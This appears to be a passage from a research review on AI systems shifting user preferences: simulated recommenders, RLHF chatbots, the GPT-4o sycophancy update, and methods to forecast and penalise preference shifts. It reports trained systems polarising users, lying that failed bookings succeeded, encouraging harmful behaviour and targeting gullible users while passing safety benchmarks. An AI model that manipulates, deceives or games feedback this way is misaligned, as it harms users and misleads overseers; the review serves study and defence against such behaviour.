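Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation rule into their simulation. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that is greater than one on average, and the probability is capped at 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and centrists do not change. The rule simplifies a finding from field research that exposure to opposing views often made people more partisan. The simulation therefore tests whether a learning algorithm would find and use such an effect if it existed, and provides no evidence that recommendations polarise anyone.

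The Q-learning agent learned to make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, though these got few clicks. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not change. It used the same strategy on four kinds of partisan user that were not in its training.

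The strategy gained very little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the agent with a crude baseline, which recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks to whichever source has had the best click rate, and the baseline got a similar total. By rough arithmetic, showing the strong left user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. The tampering agent can get at most 0.75 × 15, or about 11, in the second half, plus perhaps three before that. The baseline also polarises users by accident, since about a third of its random recommendations come from the opposing side.

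Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying because of the small gain, since training runs repeatedly arrived at the tampering policy when a nearly equal alternative was available. Their choice of algorithm probably explains much of this. They used a form of Q-learning that provably converges towards the optimal policy, so even a slight advantage would eventually be enough. The larger neural-network recommenders that companies use have no such guarantee and might learn a harmless policy that is almost as good. However, Carroll and colleagues found preference shifts with a more elaborate simulated recommender in 2022.

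### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give the full account of the chatbot experiment that Carroll described in his talk. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training made it behave almost entirely well in their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. They did this in four settings:

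| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A conversation in which they took the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
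| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful, including the largest, which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Most of this evidence shows chatbots gaming a person's feedback rather than changing their preferences. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot panders to a wish or opinion the user already had. In the booking setting, the chatbot exploits the user's ignorance, and the user would still be annoyed to learn the truth. Under a DR-MDP, the lie would still count as influence because cognitive states include beliefs. The advice setting comes closest to the conversion of Bob. The user is undecided at first, the chatbot makes the harmful choice more likely, and making that choice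 raises the user's ratings for the rest of the conversation. But the researchers themselves specified that users who made the choice would enjoy it, and they describe that setup as unrealistic.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues divided the users into a "gameable" group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group, who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and behave properly with everyone else. This result did not depend on the descriptions calling users gullible. Such targeting is also hard to detect. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

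To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This had little effect on the behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, which the filter was worse at recognising.

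The experiment's conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The result therefore provides little evidence about the slow conversions that Theorem 1 describes, in which the system incurs losses for some time before it gains. The experiment also involved no real users. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues in which real people rated answers to factual and coding questions, and training on human feedback led the models to mislead their raters. That experiment concerned people's beliefs about whether an answer was correct, which are easier to measure than preferences and probably easier to restore.

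### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

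OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the user data was positive. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that real ratings can push a deployed model towards pleasing people in ways its developer did not intend. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described only their combined effect. The company also reported only on the model's behaviour, not on any change in its users, and those who enjoyed the flattery may already have liked being flattered.

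### How steady are people's preferences without AI?

With real people, researchers have to infer preferences from answers and choices, which vary for many reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to influence them. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Every session had 60 of these comparisons, six of which came up twice. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

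On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group of participants than for the most consistent group.

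The study measured how stated moral preferences changed without AI involvement, which gives an idea of how much change to expect from people left alone. If a tenth of a chatbot's users answer a question differently after two weeks, the chatbot may not be the cause, so an experiment needs a comparison group that did not use it. Even a real change can be hard to interpret. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, and their choices alone do not show whether they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired.

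The way researchers ask for a preference can also change the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) They taught participants a game in which a vehicle gains or loses points as it crosses a grid, then had them compare pairs of short paths. People can judge a path by the points it collects or by how far it departs from the best possible play, and the two can conflict when a path picks up a coin but leads away from the goal. The scoring rules stayed the same throughout, so any difference between groups came from how people turned rewards into preferences.

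In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's points total, 43 saw how far each path departed from best play, and 42 saw neither. Seeing either number shifted people's choices significantly towards the corresponding standard, though nobody had told them to use it. Training people to apply one of the standards, with ten people in each group, also shifted their choices towards it. Changing only the question had a small effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices significantly towards the points total, but asking which path showed better decision-making made no significant difference.

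These experiments changed expressed preferences, using interventions that researchers chose rather than ones a system had learned. The groups in the later experiments were also very small. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to detect preference change by asking people questions. If an AI system changes how a question appears on the screen, that may change people's answers without changing what they care about.

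### Recommendation feeds and political attitudes

The best field evidence on feeds concerns political attitudes. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the platform and moved towards more conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no significant effect on which party they identified with or on how hostile they felt towards the other side.

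Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found so little. As Nature Asia notes in its summary of the X experiment, which had 4,965 participants, those earlier experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the researchers turned it off. On X, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. In DR-MDP terms, part of the lasting change was in the outside world, in the list of accounts each user follows, which can keep influencing that user. A chronological feed is therefore a different baseline after exposure to the algorithm than before it.

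Policy priorities are the closest thing the researchers measured to preferences in the sense these models use. The experiment does not show that changing these priorities increased engagement. Engagement and attitudes both changed, but the feed may have been more engaging for reasons unrelated to politics, and the shift in attitudes may have been a side effect.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that slanted video recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The researchers built a video site modelled on YouTube and ran four studies on it with nearly 9,000 participants. Participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose further videos from real YouTube recommendations, up to five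 in all. The researchers rearranged the recommendations so that some participants saw mostly videos that agreed with the one they had just watched, while others saw an equal mix of both sides. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the method.

Exposure in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* averaged only 23 minutes, compared with seven weeks on X. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible people, and that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. Their slanted recommendations also followed a fixed rule, whereas a system that learned from the results could look for the few videos that change a particular person's mind, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment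 picked out 2% of users. The null result does count against the idea that a single session of one-sided videos changes most people's politics, and anyone who simulates users with such a strong short-term effect should have to justify it.

The kind of content may matter more than its political balance. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it measurably affects how people feel about their opponents. The expert was commenting on another X experiment, which measured short-term effects in the most heated phase of the 2024 US election campaign, among users whose feeds were already full of politics.

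### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Chatbot trials have come closer to measuring what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from addiction research between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but some people come to want a thing more while liking it less.

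The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to a language model's internal activity or subtracting it. This produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest versions expressed emotion and claimed to have experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

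In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. People's desire for the chatbot did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the four weeks, mostly in the last one, when they were about to lose access. At the end, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for their answers at the start. Among people who had only a single conversation, there was no significant difference in this inclination a month later.

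Over the month, wanting went up while liking went down for 23% of participants. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. If the conversations are also about personal and emotional matters, they estimate one more for every 11 people. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health.

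Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. In the one behavioural test, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. The proportion was highest for the moderately warm version, but overall it did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots. The effects on attachment and on demand for companionship also peaked at moderate warmth.

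A four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that a chatbot's design affects how attached users become to it. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises it, emotional dependence varied with the topic of conversation and with whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it.

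Kirk and colleagues' trial is the clearest evidence so far that a chatbot's manner can change what people say they want from AI. But the researchers set the chatbot's warmth by hand, and the chatbot did not learn from participants' reactions, so the trial does not show that training would lead a chatbot to influence people this way. Kirk and colleagues argue that it might, because developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking chatbots have their greatest advantage.

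Whether a system would keep gaining from the change depends on what it is rewarded for. People found the relationship-seeking chatbots slightly less engaging with each session, so a system rewarded for the rating of each conversation would have received a little less reward as the weeks went by. A system rewarded for the number of conversations could have received more, if the people who said they wanted AI companionship then sought it out.

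## Can preference shifts be estimated and penalised before deployment?

A randomised trial can show how a recommender changes people's preferences, but only by exposing people to it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to predict these changes before deployment. A platform could use its existing records of what it showed users and what they clicked on to learn how their preferences respond to content. It could then forecast how a new recommender would change those preferences, and penalise the recommender during training for changes that nobody has agreed to trust.

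Preference shifts don't show up in engagement figures if users keep clicking as before. Earlier simulations tracked preferences, but their designers wrote the rules of preference change by hand, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did with their polarisation rule. The new proposal was to learn those rules from data.

### From clicks to preferences

The model represents a user's preferences at step t as a vector $u_t$, a list of numbers, and the item they choose as a vector $x_t$ of the same length. Engagement is the product of the two:

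$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^{\top} x_t$$

In the experiments, the user's preference vector and the item vector lie on the unit circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. An item that points the same way as the user's preferences scores 1, one 60 degrees away scores 0.5, and one in the opposite direction scores −1.

At each step the recommender shows a slate, $s_t$, and the user picks one item from it. The platform records the slate and the choice but never observes u. To get from one to the other, Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the user's choice model, the rule that links preferences to clicks. They use the conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics:

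$$\mathbb{P}(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \;\propto\; \mathbb{P}(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u_t}$$

Here $\mathbb{P}(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and β measures how reliably the user picks what they prefer. A user who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. Suppose half the slate is football, which scores 1 for this user, and half is cooking, which scores 0.5. With β at 1 the user picks football 62% of the time, and with β at 4 they pick it 88% of the time.

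A transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, then reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. Write $h_t$ for the user's history of slates and choices up to step t. The choice model turns the distribution into a prediction of the next click by adding up over every possible set of next preferences, u:

$$\mathbb{P}(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, h_t) = \sum_{u} \mathbb{P}(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, u)\; \mathbb{P}(u_{t+1} = u \mid h_t)$$

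Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the recorded clicks. The training data don't include preferences, but the network can predict clicks only through u, so to predict them well it has to learn something about how preferences change.

The network could still learn the wrong preferences, since different preferences can produce the same clicks. Someone who clicks on football two-thirds of the time may have a mild, steady liking for it, or may want it badly on most days and not at all on others. The researchers limited the network's output to a blend of four bell-shaped curves around the circle, and in their experiments this was enough to recover roughly the right preferences.

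### Forecasting a recommender that nobody has used

Suppose a user has spent T steps with the old recommender, π, and the company wants to know what their preferences would be at a later step H if it switched them to a new one, π′. The forecast works as follows:

1. The network reads the user's real slates and choices up to step T and outputs a distribution over their preferences at the next step.
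2. The company runs π′ on the same history to get the slate it would show.
3. The choice model combines the preferences and the slate into a probability for each item, and the program draws one at random as the user's simulated click.
4. The program adds the slate and the simulated click to the history, as if they had really happened, and goes back to the start, until it reaches step H.
5. It repeats the whole simulation many times and averages the predicted preferences.

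Repeating this for many users gives a picture of where π′ would take the whole population, which a designer could look at before launch.

After the first simulated step, the network's inputs are histories that no user has produced, so it has to generalise. Carroll and colleagues expect this to work only if the platform has collected its data under many different recommenders.

The old recommender may also have already influenced users' present preferences. A company might therefore want to know how a user's preferences would have developed if π′ had been in place from the day they joined. To estimate this, the researchers train one network to infer the user's initial preferences from later clicks, and another to predict later preferences from that estimate. The first network recovers only the initial preferences, not the user's other initial characteristics that would have affected how they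 changed.

To see how good the forecasts are, one needs to know how good they could possibly be. In a simulation the researchers know the true rules of change, so they can calculate the best possible estimate exactly. Let z be the user's full internal state, which includes u and anything else that affects their later behaviour. The calculation keeps a probability for every possible z. When a click arrives, it raises the probability of the states that made that click likely, and then it moves every state forward by the true dynamics:

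$$\mathbb{P}(z_t \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \mathbb{P}(x_t \mid s_t, z_t)\; \mathbb{P}(z_t \mid h_{t-1})$$

$$\mathbb{P}(z_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_{z_t} \mathbb{P}(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)\; \mathbb{P}(z_t \mid h_t)$$

After the last real click, the calculation continues with only the second step, using the slates that π′ would show. This is a non-homogeneous hidden Markov model. It is "hidden" because nobody observes z, and "non-homogeneous" because the way z changes depends on the slate, which differs from one timestep to the next.

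### The simulated users

The rules of change come from an economic theory. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe people who adopt the worldview through which they will judge their own experiences. In choosing one, they give some weight to how the future looks from their present worldview and some to how it would look from the new one. Carroll and colleagues adapt this so that a user with preferences $u_t$ values a possible next set of preferences, u′, at

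$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \lambda\, x'^{\top} u_t + (1-\lambda)\, x'^{\top} u' \,\big]$$

where x′ is the item they expect to consume next. The probability of adopting u′ grows exponentially with V. The experiments set λ to 0.9, which puts nine-tenths of the weight on present preferences, so people change gradually. In the original theory the pull can be much stronger. For a person with two possible actions, Bernheim and colleagues prove in their online appendix that the best worldview to adopt is always one of the two extremes, except that someone exactly at the threshold is indifferent between them.

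The recommender influences users' preferences by changing what they expect to see. After each slate, users expect the next one to exaggerate the same mix, with each item's expected share proportional to the cube of its current share. Someone who has just seen 60% football and 40% cookery expects 77% football next time. This gives them a reason to like football more, because they would then enjoy more of what they expect to be shown.

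The researchers then gave the recommender a reason to manipulate users by making β, the reliability of choice, depend on where on the circle a user's preferences lie. β has a low peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a high peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users who choose more reliably get more engagement from the same feed. By a rough calculation, a feed with equal amounts of everything produces average engagement of 0.45 per step for someone at 80 degrees and 0.86 for someone at 270 degrees. Both positions therefore attract users, but the recommender gets much more engagement from those at 270 degrees.

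The simulated users start near 130 degrees, and under a random feed most drift towards 80, the nearer peak. An item at 270 degrees is worth −0.77 to a user at 130, so to move users there, a recommender has to start with content they dislike. Like Bob's AI, it faces a trade-off between a loss now and easier rewards later.

The data consisted of 10,000 simulated ten-step histories, with 7,500 used for training and the rest for testing. Given part of a history, the network predicted the next preferences almost as well as the exact calculation did. It also forecast fairly accurately how 1,000 users' preferences would drift under a purely random feed. This second test was easy because in half the histories the recommender had shown an even spread of content 80% of the time, as the random feed does. The researchers chose this setup to represent a company whose past systems resemble the one it regards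 as safe. The network was somewhat less accurate at estimating what users' preferences would have been under a different recommender from the start.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

A forecast says where users will end up but not whether anyone should mind. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change. They ask designers to name some courses of preference change that they more or less trust, called safe shifts, and to treat large departures from these as suspect. They offer two:

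- Initial preferences. The user goes on wanting what they wanted at the start, $u_0$.
- Natural preference shifts. The user's preferences develop as they would under a recommender that picks content at random, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$.

The researchers call the first of these very crude, since people change their minds all the time and nobody should want a system that tries to prevent this. The random recommender is used as the inaction policy because a feed has to show something.

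They measure the distance between the preferences a policy π induces and a safe shift by taking the items the user actually chose under π and scoring them twice:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\big]$$

If the system has moved a user from 130 to 270 degrees and the user now picks items at 270, they score each item at 1. Under their initial preferences they would have scored it at −0.77, so each step adds 1.77 to the distance D. D only measures disagreement about items the user consumed. If a system changed someone's opinion of cookery but never showed them cookery content, D would stay at zero.

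In training, the recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple $\nu_1$ of its distance from initial preferences and a multiple $\nu_2$ of its distance from natural ones. Each distance contains engagement with a plus sign and the safe self's score with a minus sign, so the terms collect into

$$(1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\, E_{\text{now}} + \nu_1\, E_{\text{start}} + \nu_2\, E_{\text{rnd}}$$

where $E_{\text{now}}$, $E_{\text{start}}$ and $E_{\text{rnd}}$ are the expected total scores that the items chosen under π get from the user's present, initial and natural preferences. The experiments give the three terms equal weight, which amounts to setting both multiples to one-third. The penalty thus turns into a panel of three judges: the user as they are now, the user as they were, and the user as they would have become under a random feed.

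Such a panel would protect natural Bob. Converting him over ten steps scores 800 by his preferences at each moment, but the other two judges are both natural Bob and each give it −1,000, so the total is −1,200. Leaving him alone scores 100 from each judge, for a total of 300. A longer horizon no longer helps the AI, because the negative scores from the other two judges grow with every step.

The result is less reassuring if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins, because his initial self then favours the content at every step. After the first step, showing it earns 100 − 100 + 100 = 100, where the −100 comes from the Bob who would have recovered. Leaving him alone earns −80 a step because his initial self hates it, so the penalised system keeps him a conspiracy theorist. A baseline of initial preferences protects whatever preferences people arrive with, including those that an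 earlier recommender gave them.

### What the penalty achieved

The researchers trained recommenders with and without the penalty, and with long and short horizons. In the first set of experiments, the recommenders learned on the true simulated users, and the researchers scored the recommenders using exact knowledge of those users' preferences. Each figure is a total for one user, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

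| Scored by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by herding users into one small region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, what they then watched was on the whole worth nothing to them. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, though less far. A short horizon therefore reduced the problem here but did not eliminate it, which is one reason to look for other ways to remove the incentive. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users close to where they started or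 where they would have drifted anyway.

The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to a recommendation method from ten years ago, and they regard that as an economically large loss. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure engagement differently. The loss would also be smaller for a company that now runs a short-sighted recommender, since its engagement would fall from 5.71 to 5.28, or by under 8%.

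Two other figures in the table are odd. The penalised short-sighted recommender got more engagement than the unpenalised one, though their objectives differed only in the penalty. A short-sighted system ignores how its recommendations affect users later, so those effects are partly luck, and the researchers call its behaviour under the penalty somewhat arbitrary. The penalised long-horizon recommender scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their present ones (5.28), which makes the "distance" D between the two −0.93. Because D, unlike a true distance, can be negative, a system trained to reduce it gains by satisfying users' initial preferences better than their present ones.

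### When the recommender learns from the forecasts

A real company could not read its users' preferences, and would not want to let an unfinished recommender loose on them to see what it learned. The second set of experiments therefore used the learned model of users as a simulator, both to train the recommenders and to score them. The researchers then compared those estimated scores with the true ones:

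| Scored by | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Preferences under a random feed | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The simulator worked well for training. The penalised recommender trained in it reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 16.05 for the one trained on the true users, and the penalty reduced engagement by only 14%.

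The model was less reliable for detecting harmful recommenders. Its estimates were good for the harmless recommender but poor for the harmful one, whose sum it put at more than twice the true figure. It also got the sign of one of the three scores wrong, predicting that users' natural selves would have quite liked content they would in fact have disliked. For the unpenalised recommender from the first experiment, it again overestimated the sum, at 8.91 compared with a true value of 6.33. Such errors are probably to be expected, because a recommender that moves users' preferences somewhere new also takes the model beyond the data it learned from, making the forecasts least reliable for the systems that most need checking.

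Carroll and colleagues reply that the estimates rank the recommenders correctly, which is what a designer choosing between them needs. The estimates do rank penalised recommenders correctly against unpenalised ones, where the gap is wide. But they reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders, giving 15.15 to the one that learned in the simulator and 14.87 to the one that learned on the true users, which is slightly better.

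### Is the sum a fair test?

The researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the same sum they then used to judge them. A system usually does better on the measure it was trained for, so the result of 16.05 shows that the training worked, but does not by itself show that users were better off. The researchers defend the sum by arguing that nobody knows the true value of a change in preferences, that current systems in effect set that value to zero, and that averaging several reasonable definitions hedges against any one being wrong. They also point to plots in which the recommenders with low sums are the ones that visibly push users' preferences together. This evidence doesn't rely on the sum, but it does depend on readers agreeing with the researchers about what looks bad.

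The conclusion does not depend much on weighting the scores equally. Given the figures in the first table, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender would outscore the penalised one only if engagement were weighted more than about five times as heavily as each of the other scores.

### What the choice model takes for granted

All of the method's estimates of preferences depend on the assumed link between preferences and clicks. Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is nearly unavoidable. Some algorithms learn the hidden dynamics and the link to observations together, but by their account the standard one requires linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size, and neither condition holds for people. They add that earlier work on preference shifts assumed far more, namely the full dynamics.

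They also tested the effect of a wrong assumption by giving the network an incorrect curve for β. A modest error did little harm and a bigger one did more. A wrong choice model also predicted clicks less well, which a company can measure without knowing anyone's preferences. The company could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. But this only rules out errors that show up in clicks, and some don't, as with the two football fans who had the same click rate.

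People may also choose in ways that no version of the formula allows for. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore a recommendation to keep it from changing them. An analyst using a logit model would mistake this for dislike of the recommended item.

The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate, though the researchers note that one could add the option of picking nothing. On a real platform people can leave, and this may be the main check on a recommender that has to annoy users before it can change their preferences. In *Stay or Stray* (2026), the rate at which each group of users turns up changes along with the recommender's parameters. A recommender that neglects a minority taste could then lose the people who hold it, and the average preferences of its users would shift as they left.

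### Is a random feed natural?

For Carroll and colleagues, natural change is ideally how a person's preferences would develop if the person knew all the available content and had full control over that development. No data could come from such a person, so they approximate this ideal with a random feed, reasoning that it at least excludes the recommender's own choices.

It does not take influence out of the picture. In a model called biased assimilation, people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike:

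$$u_{t+1} \;\propto\; u_t + \eta\, (x_t^{\top} u_t)\, x_t$$

The size of each move depends on η and on how strongly the person feels about the item. Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reports an earlier result by Hązła and colleagues that, in this model, the population almost surely polarises in the long run if everyone sees the same content, picked uniformly at random. If real people behaved this way, a penalty for departing from natural shifts would penalise a recommender for keeping them from polarising. Dean and Morgenstern studied how to choose content that keeps a user's preferences roughly where they are, which is the other safe shift and has its own drawback.

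A random sample of a real catalogue would not be neutral either. In the experiments the content was spread evenly around the circle, but a video platform's catalogue contains what people found worth uploading, which depends on what earlier recommenders promoted. Few people would put up with a random feed for long. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would cut engagement on Netflix by 16%, and think the true loss would probably be larger because users would come to trust the recommendations less.

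The penalty also applies to changes that most people would welcome. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) describes consumers who find out what they like only by trying things, and who learn little if those things always come in the same combinations. Someone who has only seen opera clips in car adverts may not know whether they like opera. A good recommender would help them find out faster than a random one, but the resulting shift would count as a departure under D. The reply is that the list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete. A large distance is a reason to investigate, and designers can add further safe shifts as they come to trust them.

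Kanwal and Tran propose a similar limit, which caps how far expected preferences under the AI can be from those under a baseline policy, both in total and at any one step. They suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor may be a human tutor. They also warn that comparison with non-intervention is not enough when people are already on a harmful course, as with addiction. Because their cap compares averages, it could miss a system that was equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right, since the person's expected position could stay the same.

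### Learning preference change from real records

Carroll and colleagues ran all their experiments on simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences to check their estimates. They designed the network to use only slates and choices so that a platform could apply it to its own records. They say that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world, and that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They also acknowledge that u describes what a person prefers in the moment and may miss what they want in the long term.

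*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei et al., 2022) models three effects known from psychology: people come to like what is familiar, they respond to whether an experience beats their expectations, and their enjoyment of a novelty wears off. Familiarity and boredom have opposite effects, so the same month of football videos could leave a person wanting more or fewer of them. Forecasting a preference shift therefore requires knowing which effect is stronger, and for whom.

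Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated film viewers were recommended only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate such films higher. The researchers take this as a sign of realism, since familiarity has that effect on people, though they ask for further validation. Because a language model's training data includes descriptions of the familiarity effect, the model may reproduce the effect without matching its strength among a given platform's users.

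The Netflix model comes closest to applying the method to real data. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. As in the simulations, a user's interest in a title is the product of a preference vector and a title vector, a neural network computes the preference vector from the user's viewing history, and a logit model converts interest into choices. Unlike the simulations, the Netflix model allows users to watch nothing. It also gives a title a bonus for appearing among the recommendations, to separate the effect of prominence from the user's preferences.

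The researchers also checked their forecasts against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. Netflix showed each group more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The model predicted fairly well which titles people would turn to when others became less prominent, with a correlation of 0.86 between forecast and result.

This shows that a model of the right general kind can forecast real people's choices under a changed recommender, but not that it can forecast their preferences. Zielnicki and colleagues report how much people would watch and how varied their viewing would be, but not how their preference vectors would change. Those vectors would be hard to interpret anyway, because they summarise what a person has watched. If someone watches three cookery shows, their vector moves towards cookery, whether the shows gave them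 the taste or they already had it. Economists have long tried to separate these two explanations, but Zielnicki and colleagues say that doing so was not their main aim.

Other work on real records tracks preferences to improve recommendations. *PET* (2025) estimates how each user's interests are spread over a fixed set of clusters, using data from Yelp, MovieLens and a short-video platform, and *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning* (2025) traces how listeners move between genres. *MEMOIR* (2026) measured drift in Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing, and found that the kinds of product a person reviews in one period barely resemble those in the next, with an average divergence of 0.795, where 1 would mean no overlap. It concludes that changing preferences are the norm, but people who have just bought a coat and a camera usually buy something else next even if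 their preferences haven't changed.

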